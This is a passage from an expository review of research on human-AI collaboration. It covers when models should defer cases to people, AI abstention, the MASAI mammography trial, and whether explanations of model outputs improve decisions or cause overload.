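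The value of *k* depends on what else the person could do with the time. If a department has a backlog, *k* is high and the model should handle more cases. If staff would otherwise be idle, *k* is close to zero. When some mistakes do more harm than others, as with a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall, the organisation has to compare expected harm instead of error rates.

### Teaching a model to defer

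The simplest deferral system hands over to a person every case on which the model's confidence falls below a cut-off. This needs no data about people, but if the person is even less accurate than the model on those cases, handing them over makes the results worse.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, address this by including the person's past answers in the model's training. For each training case, the system produces an answer and a probability of deferring to the person. Training aims to reduce the sum of the model's error weighted by the probability of keeping the case, the person's error weighted by the probability of deferring, and a penalty for using the person. This encourages the model to do well on cases where people are weak, since the person can handle the others.

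Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, add "defer" to the categories a model can choose. A model that sorts X-rays into "normal" and "abnormal" would have "defer" as a third option. Training always rewards the correct category, and it also rewards "defer" whenever the person was right about that case. They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this method arrives at the best possible deferral rule.

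Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, showed that Mozannar and Sontag's method gives unreliable estimates of how likely the person is to be right, and proposed a version with better estimates. An organisation needs reliable probabilities if it wants to apply its own value of *k*/*L*. Researchers have also built systems that decide when a person would benefit from advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, describe one that adapts to each decision maker's strengths, as well as several methods that train language models not to answer when they are uncertain.

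All methods that account for the person's skill need records of people's answers on cases with known outcomes. A hospital may have thousands of X-rays but only a few hundred readings by any one radiologist. It can pool the readings, but the rule for assigning cases will then suit an average radiologist, who may not resemble the one on duty. The rule also becomes outdated as staff learn or leave.

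### When people do the sorting

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, compared letting the model hand cases to people with letting people hand cases to the model. They used a classification task on which the model did better than people. People and the model together outperformed the model alone only when the model handed cases to people.

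According to an earlier version of the study, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), participants diligently tried to follow a delegation strategy that the researchers gave them, but failed because they didn't know which cases they were likely to get wrong. In the deferral rule, this means they misjudged *e*ₕ. Their effort suggests that the cause wasn't a dislike of relying on an algorithm. The model, by contrast, gained even from working with people whose own accuracy was low.

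Fügener and colleagues call this missing ability metaknowledge and say people are unaware that they lack it, so telling people to "use the model when you are unsure" probably won't fix the problem. Professionals may know their limits better than participants in an experiment. The endoscopists in the colorectal study were more accurate when they felt surer of a diagnosis. An organisation can use the confidence ratings from its pilot to check whether its staff are also right more often when they are more confident. If they aren't, a fixed rule should assign the cases.

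### When the model withholds advice

Sorting cases means that people sometimes get no advice from the model. This is called abstention, and in systems where the person decides every case anyway, it differs from deferral. Abstaining on some cases could affect how people treat the advice they get on others.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested this with 455 people who made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants made a choice, saw a language model's advice and could then change their answer. For about half of the participants, the model gave advice every time. The others first read that the model would advise only when its input was likely to help, and then saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

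| Group | Measure | Advice every time | Advice withheld twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | Followed the advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| | Mental burden (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Everyone else (340 people) | Followed the advice | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| | Mental burden (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

Self-rated experts, the quarter of participants who rated their own financial skill highest, found the task less tiring when the model sometimes gave no advice. They also followed more of its later advice, seemingly because abstention prevented a decline in how often they followed it. On questions they had first answered wrongly, experts who always received advice followed 57% of it early on and 41% later, while those with the selective model went from 61% to 67%.

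For everyone else, abstention did not change the burden. They followed advice less often, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance. Because three-quarters of the participants were in this group, their drop would roughly cancel the experts' rise in an overall average. An organisation testing a selective model on mixed staff should therefore look at the results for confident and less confident users separately.

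Wolczynski and colleagues think the lighter burden explains why experts followed more advice, but by their own estimate it accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point difference. Confidence also mattered more than competence, since participants' accuracy didn't predict how they responded to abstention.

The experiment doesn't show whether a selective model improves decisions in ordinary use. All the advice in the experiment was good, so following more of it could do no harm. A real model is sometimes wrong, and experts who follow more of its advice could make more mistakes. The researchers also chose at random which advice to withhold. A model that withheld advice for a good reason, such as low confidence, could help people more.

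### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest test of sorting so far is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. For the other half, a model first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists then read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the rest. The radiologists saw the score and, if it was 8 or higher, marks on suspicious areas.

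The final results appeared in January 2026. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) brings these together with the trial's earlier findings.

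| Measure | Two radiologists | Sorted by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers that screening found) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | – | 44% lower |

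Sending every mammogram to a single radiologist would have cut the workload by about half. The actual reduction was close to that, so few mammograms can have needed a second reader. Screening still found 29% more cancers, with no increase in false alarms.

The result for interval cancers is less clear. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases" because there were 82 interval cancers with the model and 93 without it. That is a 12% drop, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which was its aim, but it didn't establish a decrease.

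The rise in sensitivity therefore comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. Some of these may have been growing too slowly to ever harm the woman, and finding those would have led to unnecessary treatment. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI also combined sorting with advice, since the radiologists saw the model's scores and marks. The saving in work clearly came from the sorting, but the extra detections could have come from the marks, from knowing which scans were high-risk, or from both. A hospital that copied only the sorting might save as much work without finding more cancers.

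The value of the saved time depends on how radiologists use it. Gommers said in a statement quoted by the health-care publication AJMC that they could turn to other clinical tasks, which might shorten waiting times. However, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (2026) found that halving the screen-reading in Norway would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload. Reading a screening mammogram takes 30 to 60 seconds, and radiologists at breast centres have many other duties.

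In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, whereas the Vara system described earlier lets the model clear some on its own. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian analysis of 30,724 past exams. It estimated that if radiologists had read only the exams that a model rated high-risk, they would have had about 70% fewer to read, and the programme would have missed 2.7% of the cancers it had found.

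If screening finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women, a deferral rule that misses 2.7% of them would miss one extra cancer for about every 6,200 women screened. With two readers per exam, cutting readings by 70% would save around 8,600 readings for those women, or 72 to 144 hours at 30 to 60 seconds per reading. A screening programme would have to decide whether a radiologist could do more good with those hours than by finding that one cancer. The calculation may underestimate the model's benefit because it leaves out any cancers that the radiologists overlooked and the model would have flagged.

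### Extracting data for meta-analyses

Researchers who combine the results of many clinical trials must first copy the relevant data from each published report. This work is slow, and the data range from the number of patients to a judgement about whether the trial's design could have biased its results.

Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, tested how well three language models extracted statistical results, risk-of-bias assessments and basic study characteristics from trials in hypertension, diabetes and orthopaedics. Most of what all three models extracted was right (high precision), but they missed much of what they should have found (poor recall). Prompts written for the specific type of data worked best and raised recall by up to 15%.

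Based on these results, Li and colleagues propose three tiers of automation and assign each type of data to a tier according to its complexity and risk. This is more useful than a single decision about whether to automate extraction, but the benchmark measured how well models extract data, not how accurate people and models would be under the three tiers. We also can't tell from complexity and risk whether a person would do better than a model. To find out, a research team would need to have people extract some of the same data and compare their error rates with the models' for each type.

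Because the models tend to leave things out, checking only what they return is not enough. Suppose a team needs 200 values from a set of trial reports, and the model returns 150, of which 147 are right. A person who compares those 150 with the reports will correct three mistakes, but the other 50 values will still be missing. Checking a value the model has found takes seconds, while finding one it has missed may mean reading the whole report.

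A cut-off on the model's confidence wouldn't help either, because the model gives no confidence score for a value it never returned. The team could instead give the model a form with a field for every value and send each empty field to a person. In the example, the person would look for 50 values instead of 200. Some fields will be correctly empty, since trial reports often omit details, but only someone who reads the report can tell which ones.

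## Whether explanations improve decisions

Explanations are usually meant to help people notice when the model is wrong. A fair test compares people who see a prediction and an explanation with people who see only the prediction. If the second group saw neither, the measured benefit of the explanation would include any benefit from the prediction.

### What an explanation adds to a prediction

Haag makes both comparisons in a meta-analysis of 33 studies. All of them used classification tasks, and the measure was the share of decisions that people got right.

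| Comparison | Average difference (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with explanation, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Prediction with explanation, against prediction alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, in studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

Most of the improvement over working unaided therefore comes from the prediction. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a prediction and an explanation does better than about 70% of people with no help, but only about 54% of people with the prediction alone. If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is 5 percentage points, as in one of the experiments described below, the *g* of 0.09 for adding an explanation amounts to about one extra right answer in 220 decisions.

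Even that may overstate the gain. Haag graded each study's risk of bias, meaning how easily its design or reporting could have distorted the result, for instance by excluding participants after assigning them to a group. The four studies at high risk had an average gain of 0.28. The seventeen at low risk had an average gain of 0.05, which could easily be due to chance.

In some of the studies, the people who saw "the prediction alone" also saw a confidence score. A score is a kind of explanation, so these studies measure what a second explanation adds to the first.

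The kind of explanation made no reliable difference. Feature attributions added 0.11 and similar examples added 0.07, while counterfactuals subtracted 0.02, but gaps of that size would often arise by chance. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could be mildly harmful or mildly useful. Haag suspects that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than what kind it is. With a counterfactual, the reader has to imagine a different case, which may help someone exploring a problem but is little use to someone sorting cases quickly.

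### Why the reviews disagree

The 2024 review found no effect of explanations on synergy, but in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues linked explanations to greater augmentation. A link that strong would arise by chance only about 0.2% of the time. Haag found a small gain. These three results differ, but the reviews addressed different questions.

| Review | Models | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
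| Haag | Models that classify or predict | People with and without an explanation, within the same experiment |
| 2024 review | Mostly models that classify or predict | The pair and its better member, across experiments with and without explanations |
| *AutoAnalysis* | Generative models | The pair and the person alone, across experiments with and without explanations |

All three results could occur even if explanations did nothing except make people more willing to accept advice. Take the cases where only the person or only the model is right, and suppose that people accept the model's answer in a share *s* of them, regardless of which one is right. In the notation used earlier, the pair's accuracy is then

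*T* = *H* + *s*(*M* − *H*)

If an explanation raises *s* by 10 percentage points, the pair's accuracy changes by a tenth of the gap between the model's accuracy and the person's. The pair gains 2 points when the model is 20 points more accurate than the person, gains nothing when the two are equally accurate, and loses accuracy when the model is worse. *T* always stays between *H* and *M*, so greater acceptance can produce augmentation but not synergy.

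That fits the reviews fairly well. Because generative models outperformed people on the decision tasks in *AutoAnalysis*, anything that made people accept more advice would have increased augmentation there. A language model's explanation, unlike a heat map, may also contain facts or arguments that people can use directly. But experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways, such as using better models. Vaccaro and colleagues present the link as a hypothesis for future experiments.

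Haag's comparison is better evidence of the effect of explanations, because the people with explanations and the people without them did the same task with the same model. But it covers only classification, so it doesn't show whether explanations help staff who write or program with a language model.

### Accepting good and bad advice alike

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in earlier experiments where explanations seemed to help, the model alone had outperformed both the people and the pair. People in those experiments could therefore improve just by agreeing with the model more often. To remove that advantage, the researchers chose material on which people and the model were about equally accurate.

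Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. Each version of each task had about 100 participants. Some worked alone, some saw the model's prediction with a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the test questions. After each answer, all participants learned whether they were right.

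On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the model's prediction and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw highlights. On all three tasks, people and the model together did better than either alone, but explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of them.

On the beer reviews and the test questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out in the average, as the formula above predicts when the person and the model are equally good. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most of the model's mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues think that seeing such obvious mistakes may have made participants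 wary.

Better explanations didn't solve the problem. One of the researchers picked out the most convincing phrases by hand, but people did no better with these than with the automatic highlights. The researchers also showed people evidence for the second most likely answer when the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with the model less often on those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve; doubting the model helps only if the person can then find the right answer.

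Participants still liked some of these explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked phrases, with counter-evidence when confidence was low, said the model's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. An organisation that relied on a satisfaction survey would have picked a feature that didn't make decisions more accurate.

Explanations may also change who people feel is responsible. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) had 200 people sort items by price with a model's help, with or without an explanation based on the items' features. Explanations made the model seem more transparent, and people who found it more transparent were less likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice. But these people also trusted the model's competence more and held it more responsible for the result, and both were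 associated with taking more wrong advice. The experiment varied only the explanation, so the links from trust and responsibility to behaviour are correlations. A pathologist who signs a report remains accountable for it even if an explanation makes the decision feel like the model's.

### Explanations that make an answer checkable

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it helps the person verify the answer. Most explanations instead describe how the model reached its output.

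Their main example is a maze. A model predicts that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can check this answer only by solving the maze. If the model also draws the path, the person can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall, which may take much less time than finding a path. This check can confirm the answer but not refute it, because another path may exist even if the drawn one crosses a wall.

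An explanation that helps with one question can fail with another. Suppose a maze has three exits and a model has to pick the nearest. Drawing the path to its chosen exit doesn't help much, because another exit might be nearer. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help, because the person could then compare them.

Whether highlighted text is enough to verify a model's answer depends on the question. If a model gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that states this, the reader can confirm the answer without reading further. But if a model labels a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because the review may end by calling the film terrible.

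Highlights can still expose a mistake, as when a model diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. But Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom improves decisions. A model is often wrong for a reason that looks sensible, as with the film review. It can also be right for a bad reason, so a careful reader may reject a correct answer. Even a reader who isn't misled in either case has to work out the answer from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

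Checkable explanations can make even a poor model useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who sorts images into 1,000 categories with 80% accuracy, working with a model that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the model is right, and otherwise answers alone, their accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%, which is synergy but may not be worth the effort. By the earlier rule on checking time, checking the model saves time only if it takes less than a tenth as long as sorting the image unaided.

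Fok and Weld classified 29 tasks from published experiments. In five of them, the explanation made the answer checkable, and all five pairs achieved synergy. In the other 24, where it didn't, 21 pairs fell short of synergy, and the remaining three also achieved it with just a prediction and a confidence score. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations made an answer checkable, so testing the prediction about the three exits, which hasn't been done, would be a stronger test of their theory.

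### Whether people bother to check

An explanation that lets people check a model's answer helps only if they check it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. Accepting the model's answer takes no effort but risks a mistake. Checking it takes some effort, and doing the task alone usually takes more. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

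In five studies, a total of 731 people had to choose which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time, while people alone were right about 84% of the time in a pilot. In some conditions, the AI also showed its path, which ran through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Added a highlighted path to a small or medium maze | No clear change |
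| Added a highlighted path to a large maze | Fell |
| Gave the path as written directions instead of a highlight | Rose to about the level with no explanation |
| Coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall | Fell to zero, among 15 people |
| Raised the bonus for a right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents | Fell |

The small mazes were so easy that the path saved hardly any work. On the large ones it saved a lot, and overall accuracy rose too, so people weren't just rejecting more advice whether it was right or wrong. Written directions such as "left, up, right" gave the same path, but people had to trace each step on the maze themselves. The effect of the bonus also makes sense, because one suggestion in four was wrong in that study, so checking could earn a participant at most 12.5 cents per maze on average at the higher rate and a quarter of a cent at the lower one.

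The blue path is less encouraging than it looks, because software that can colour the path from the point where it crosses a wall has already detected that the answer is wrong and could withhold it. Mazes are also unusually easy to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* points out that few kinds of explanation available to developers take much less work to verify than doing the task by hand. Some everyday tasks are also easy to check. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, for instance, explanations reduced overreliance among people correcting spelling and grammar.

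### Two kinds of hard decision

Other experiments seem to contradict the maze studies. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found that explanations reduced overreliance on a model when decisions were easy but not when they were hard. They asked 200 participants to read short biographies and choose the profession of the person described from a list of five. The model suggested an answer, and about half of the participants also saw the words that had counted most for and against it.

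The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no help. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty score is 1 − (*a* − 0.2)/0.8. The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. If 60% choose the same profession, the score is 0.5.

On easy biographies, people who saw the highlighted words agreed with wrong suggestions less often than people who didn't. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones it disappeared or reversed.

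"Hard" means different things in the two experiments. A large maze takes a lot of work but has one clear answer, and the path makes that answer much quicker to check. An ambiguous biography takes no longer to read than a clear one, but several professions fit it. Highlighting the word "patients" wouldn't help anyone choose between a physician and a surgeon. To check a suggested profession, people need some idea of the right answer, which they have only when the case is easy. Zhang and colleagues think medical images are closer to the biographies, because a scan with an unclear diagnosis is no more complicated to look at than one with an obvious diagnosis.

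Their evidence is thinner than the maze evidence. It comes from 14 biographies that the model got wrong. The effect varied with difficulty to a statistically significant degree for agreement with wrong advice but not for accuracy. Because the researchers left out the biographies that the model got right, they couldn't test whether the highlights made people reject more good advice.

In a laboratory experiment, Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, showed 34 people blurred images and used scalp electrodes to measure how much mental effort each image took. Participants relied on the model sensibly when the effort was low but followed too much wrong advice when it was high. Adding a heat map made no significant difference in either case, although a study this small could have missed a modest effect.

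Reducing overreliance also doesn't always improve decisions. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time working with a model that is right 99.999% of the time. It makes sense for the person to follow the model, even though this will occasionally lead to a mistake. An explanation that made the person more sceptical would probably do harm. An organisation should therefore look at how explanations affect all decisions, including those where the model was right.

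### Explanations with feedback

People might get more from explanations if they could learn which ones tend to come with mistakes. Berger, Burton and colleagues examine this in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They went back to the 370 results in the 2024 review and recorded whether participants had received outcome feedback, meaning they found out the right answer as they went along. Participants received it in only 10 of the 74 papers.

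| Results included | Synergy with feedback (*g*) | Synergy without feedback (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| All results | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |

With explanations but no feedback, pairs clearly did worse than their better member. With both, they seem to have done better, although the interval includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. People may learn from feedback how to read the explanations. Someone who finds out that the model got a review wrong can look back at the highlighted words and see what it missed.

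The evidence for the 0.30 figure is weak. It comes from 24 results in only four papers, and none of the ten papers with feedback compared people who received it with people who didn't. One of the four is the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who gave everyone feedback and matched the model's accuracy to people's. Their pairs achieved synergy with explanations, but did just as well with only a confidence score. Those results raise the average for explanations with feedback, even though the explanations had no benefit over the confidence score.

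The direction of the results stayed the same when Berger and colleagues controlled for other features of the experiments one at a time. They describe the findings as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Until those exist, it is safer to be wary of explanations in tasks where people get little feedback. Tumour grading is such a task, and so resembles the experiments in which explanations went with worse results. A hospital could partly make up for the lack of feedback by having pathologists practise with the model on old cases with agreed grades.

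### When an explanation is worth showing

If the aim is accuracy, an explanation should help the person tell more quickly whether the output is right. For an invoice, it could show the matching line of the purchase order next to the suggested account. For a legal brief, it could show the passage from an earlier case that supports the point. For a tumour, it could mark the dividing cells, as suggested earlier, but a heat map over abnormal nuclei would leave the pathologist to make the same judgement as before. The person also needs enough knowledge to check the output, and enough time or incentive to do so. If no such explanation is available, a reliable confidence score is a reasonable default, since Bansal and colleagues found that adding explanations to it made no difference.

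When a model is more accurate than the staff but the law requires a person to decide, a persuasive explanation could raise accuracy just by making people agree with the model more often. However, it would be equally persuasive when the model was wrong. The organisation could instead show staff how accurate they and the model were in a pilot, which is a sounder reason to follow the model's advice.

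Explanations also have uses that accuracy tests don't measure, such as letting people contest a decision. An applicant who is refused a bank loan needs to know why in order to correct a mistake or apply again, and Fok and Weld cite a provision of the European Union's data protection law that gives people a "right to explanation" of some automated decisions. Here the explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its output. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation lets someone check the model's output. But an applicant who received an unfaithful explanation might spend months fixing something that had no effect on the result.

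Faithfulness also matters for finding faults in the model. A developer who looks at heat maps for a thousand scans may notice that the model often relies on marks outside the lung, and can then retrain it. The same heat maps might not help a radiologist decide about one patient. Neither the applicant nor the developer needs the explanation to appear on the decision maker's screen, so the organisation can provide it without slowing every decision.

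Finally, an explanation can help people learn. If a model found a pattern that experts missed, showing them the pattern may improve their own judgement on later cases. Haag's average doesn't cover this, because the meta-analysis left out experiments in which people saw explanations only after the task. An organisation that uses explanations for training should test its staff on new cases without the model.

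## How more explanation turns into overload

Even an explanation that is worth showing can be too long or too detailed. Extra explanation could cause overload in four ways:

- Full working memory: the explanation has more connected parts than the reader can keep in mind at once, so the reader loses the thread.
- Diverted attention: the reader could follow the explanation, but looks at it instead of the case and misses something unusual there.
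- Persuasion by length: the reader takes a long explanation as a sign that the answer is sound, and checks it less.
- Lost time: the reader makes the same decision as before, but later.

A radiologist whose working memory is full will probably notice the strain, but one persuaded by a long explanation may find the work easier than before. Ratings of effort can therefore fail to detect persuasion. Experiments also use different measures of whether a display makes things worse, including accuracy, speed, trust, understanding and stress, and a display that does badly on one can do well on another.

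### Visible workings and missed mistakes

The largest body of evidence comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. With a model's help, participants estimated the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway.

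Only the presentation of the model varied. It used either two of the facts or all eight, and it was either "clear", showing how much each fact added to the price, or a "black box", showing only the prediction. The researchers built the two-fact and eight-fact models to predict the same price for all but one of the apartments, so differences in behaviour had to come from the display.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then estimated the prices of twelve more. Participants who had a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The first ten of the twelve apartments were ordinary. The last two had odd layouts, and the model overpriced them because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. The odder one, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet.

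People who saw the clear two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. The average error in these guesses differed by as much as $129,000 between groups. But on ordinary apartments, people who saw the clear model followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box followed theirs, although copying its predictions would have made them more accurate.

On the three-bathroom apartment, people with a clear model stayed closer to the model's inflated price, so they were worse at correcting its large mistake. The researchers had expected the opposite. People with the clear two-feature version estimated $1.48 million on average, compared with the model's $1.5 million. On the other odd apartment, people with no model made the smallest errors, and people with a clear model made larger errors than people with a black box.

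A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. In a third, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they learned anything about the model, and then revised their estimates. Unlike in the first two experiments, participants corrected the model's mistakes equally well whether the model was clear or a black box.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons for the difference. One was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people's guesses about the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they made their own estimates, and people who understood the model well had guessed a price that was too high. The other was information overload. Seeing the model's workings may have kept people from noticing the odd layout. In the third experiment, they had studied each apartment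 before the model appeared.

The fourth experiment tested these ideas on 800 people, using only the two-feature model. The researchers dropped the guessing step, which removed the anchor. Half of the participants saw a red message saying that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who didn't see it, people with the clear model again corrected the mistake less than people with the black box. The message led people to correct the mistake more and eliminated the difference between the two models.

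Anchoring therefore can't fully explain the results, which fit diverted attention well. Overload is still an inference, because the researchers did not track people's eyes or measure their effort. They also specify that the overload is of visual attention, which affects what people notice on a screen, and not of working memory.

Overload does not easily explain why the number of features had little effect on whether people caught the mistakes. A display of two numbers seems to have done about as much harm as a display of eight, but eight should have been worse if the amount of information were to blame. Perhaps any visible calculation makes a price look justified, and the red message gave people a reason to doubt it. However, people with the clear two-feature model reported being only a quarter of a point more confident in its predictions on a five-point scale, and the second experiment did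 not reproduce that difference.

The amount on screen did matter in other ways. When the researchers reanalyzed the first two experiments, they found that people with the clear eight-feature model, who had the most on their screens, were the worst at guessing its predictions. They also followed it least on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped, and made the largest pricing errors. But pricing errors in the first experiment differed by at most $16,000 between the displays, or about 1% of the average price, and the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data. A bank that wants to show loan officers how its model scores applicants should therefore test the display on odd applications too, since ordinary ones might reveal almost no harm.

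### New concepts and missing parts

Counting the items on a screen is a crude way to measure how demanding an explanation is. In a 2019 experiment that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues discuss, Lage and colleagues asked people to work out what a model would predict from a set of if-then rules. Longer sets of rules made this harder, and so did defining new concepts within the rules and reusing them. Repeating the same terms had much less effect.

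A set of lending rules might define "stable income" as two years in the same job with a regular salary, and then use the term in three later rules. The reader has to remember the definition or keep looking back at it. This is the clearest case of explanation filling up working memory. But people did worse here in the sense that they found it harder to work out the model's answer, which is different from deciding badly about the case. In the apartment experiments, the people who could best predict the model were among those who missed its biggest mistake.

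Shortening an explanation can also make it harder to use. Kulesza and colleagues studied this in *Too much, too little, or just right?* (2013), using a music recommender. They distinguished soundness, which is how truthfully an explanation describes the system, from completeness, which is how much of the system it describes. Completeness did more to help people understand accurately how the system worked. When soundness was very low, people lost trust in the explanations and found them more mentally demanding, presumably because an oversimplified account didn't match what they saw the system do.

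An organisation that shortens an explanation has to be careful about what it removes. If a fraud model relies on five signals and the screen lists only one, an investigator may waste time trying to understand why two payments with the same signal got different scores.

### Effort and stress among clinicians

Medical experiments have measured effort more directly. In *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, Herm (2023) recruited 271 prospective physicians and analysed the answers of 246. Each decided whether chest X-rays showed COVID-19, with a different kind of explanation each time, and rated the mental effort from 1 to 7.

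| What the students saw | Median effort | Right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 6 | 49% | 73 seconds |
| How the model works in general | 5 | 55% | 52 seconds |
| A change that would alter the output | 5 | 65% | 50 seconds |
| Similar X-rays | 4 | 68% | 60 seconds |
| Why the model did not give the other answer | 3 | 81% | 39 seconds |
| The regions that mattered for this output | 2 | 87% | 35 seconds |

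The general account of the model was the least helpful explanation, although it contained the most information. Herm suggests that so much information may overwhelm people who aren't machine-learning experts. But having no explanation was worse on every measure, so the experiment doesn't show that less is always better. The most useful explanations were about the X-ray the student was looking at, which suggests that relevance mattered more than quantity.

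There are also reasons to doubt the size of the gains, which are far larger than the average benefit of explanations described in the previous section. Without an explanation, students did no better than chance. They may have been able to guess the model's answer from a highlighted region, and that answer was right about 96% of the time. Each student saw only one X-ray, from a pool of two, with each kind of explanation, so the choice of images could have affected the results, although a physician had checked that they were equally difficult. Herm did not test whether students could spot a wrong output, and suspects that the simplest explanations encouraged overreliance. If so, the display that students found easiest could also be the riskiest when the model is wrong.

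Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, came closer to testing the effect of the amount of explanation alone by adding information in stages. They asked 28 health professionals, most of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The participants first worked alone and then saw the model's diagnosis. Later stages added probabilities, then the suspected location of the tumour, and finally markings that showed where within that location the model's confidence was higher or lower.

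Ratings of mental demand were slightly lower in all three stages with more information than in the stage that showed only the diagnosis, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Stress rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale when the tumour's location appeared, and this was the only significant change. In the last stage, which had the most detail, stress was no higher than it had been with probabilities alone.

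Rezaeian and colleagues attribute the rise in stress to the effort of interpreting the location. That is hard to reconcile with their figures, because the same stage had the lowest rating for mental demand. They also write that the most detailed stage increased mental demand, but they estimate a small decrease. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have hidden an effect or created one. The researchers analysed accuracy by the model's confidence, not by the amount of explanation, so the study can't show whether more detail made diagnoses worse.

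### When "worse" means less trust

Other experiments measured trust instead of accuracy and also found that a moderate amount of explanation worked best. In *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec studied an online course in which students graded each other's work and an algorithm adjusted the grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless it explained how it had calculated the grade. When it gave them still more information, their trust fell again. Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally at every level of explanation.

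This resembles overload, but a disappointed student may have found more to dispute in the extra detail. Lower trust could then result from careful reading, and whether it is a worse outcome depends on whether the grade was right.

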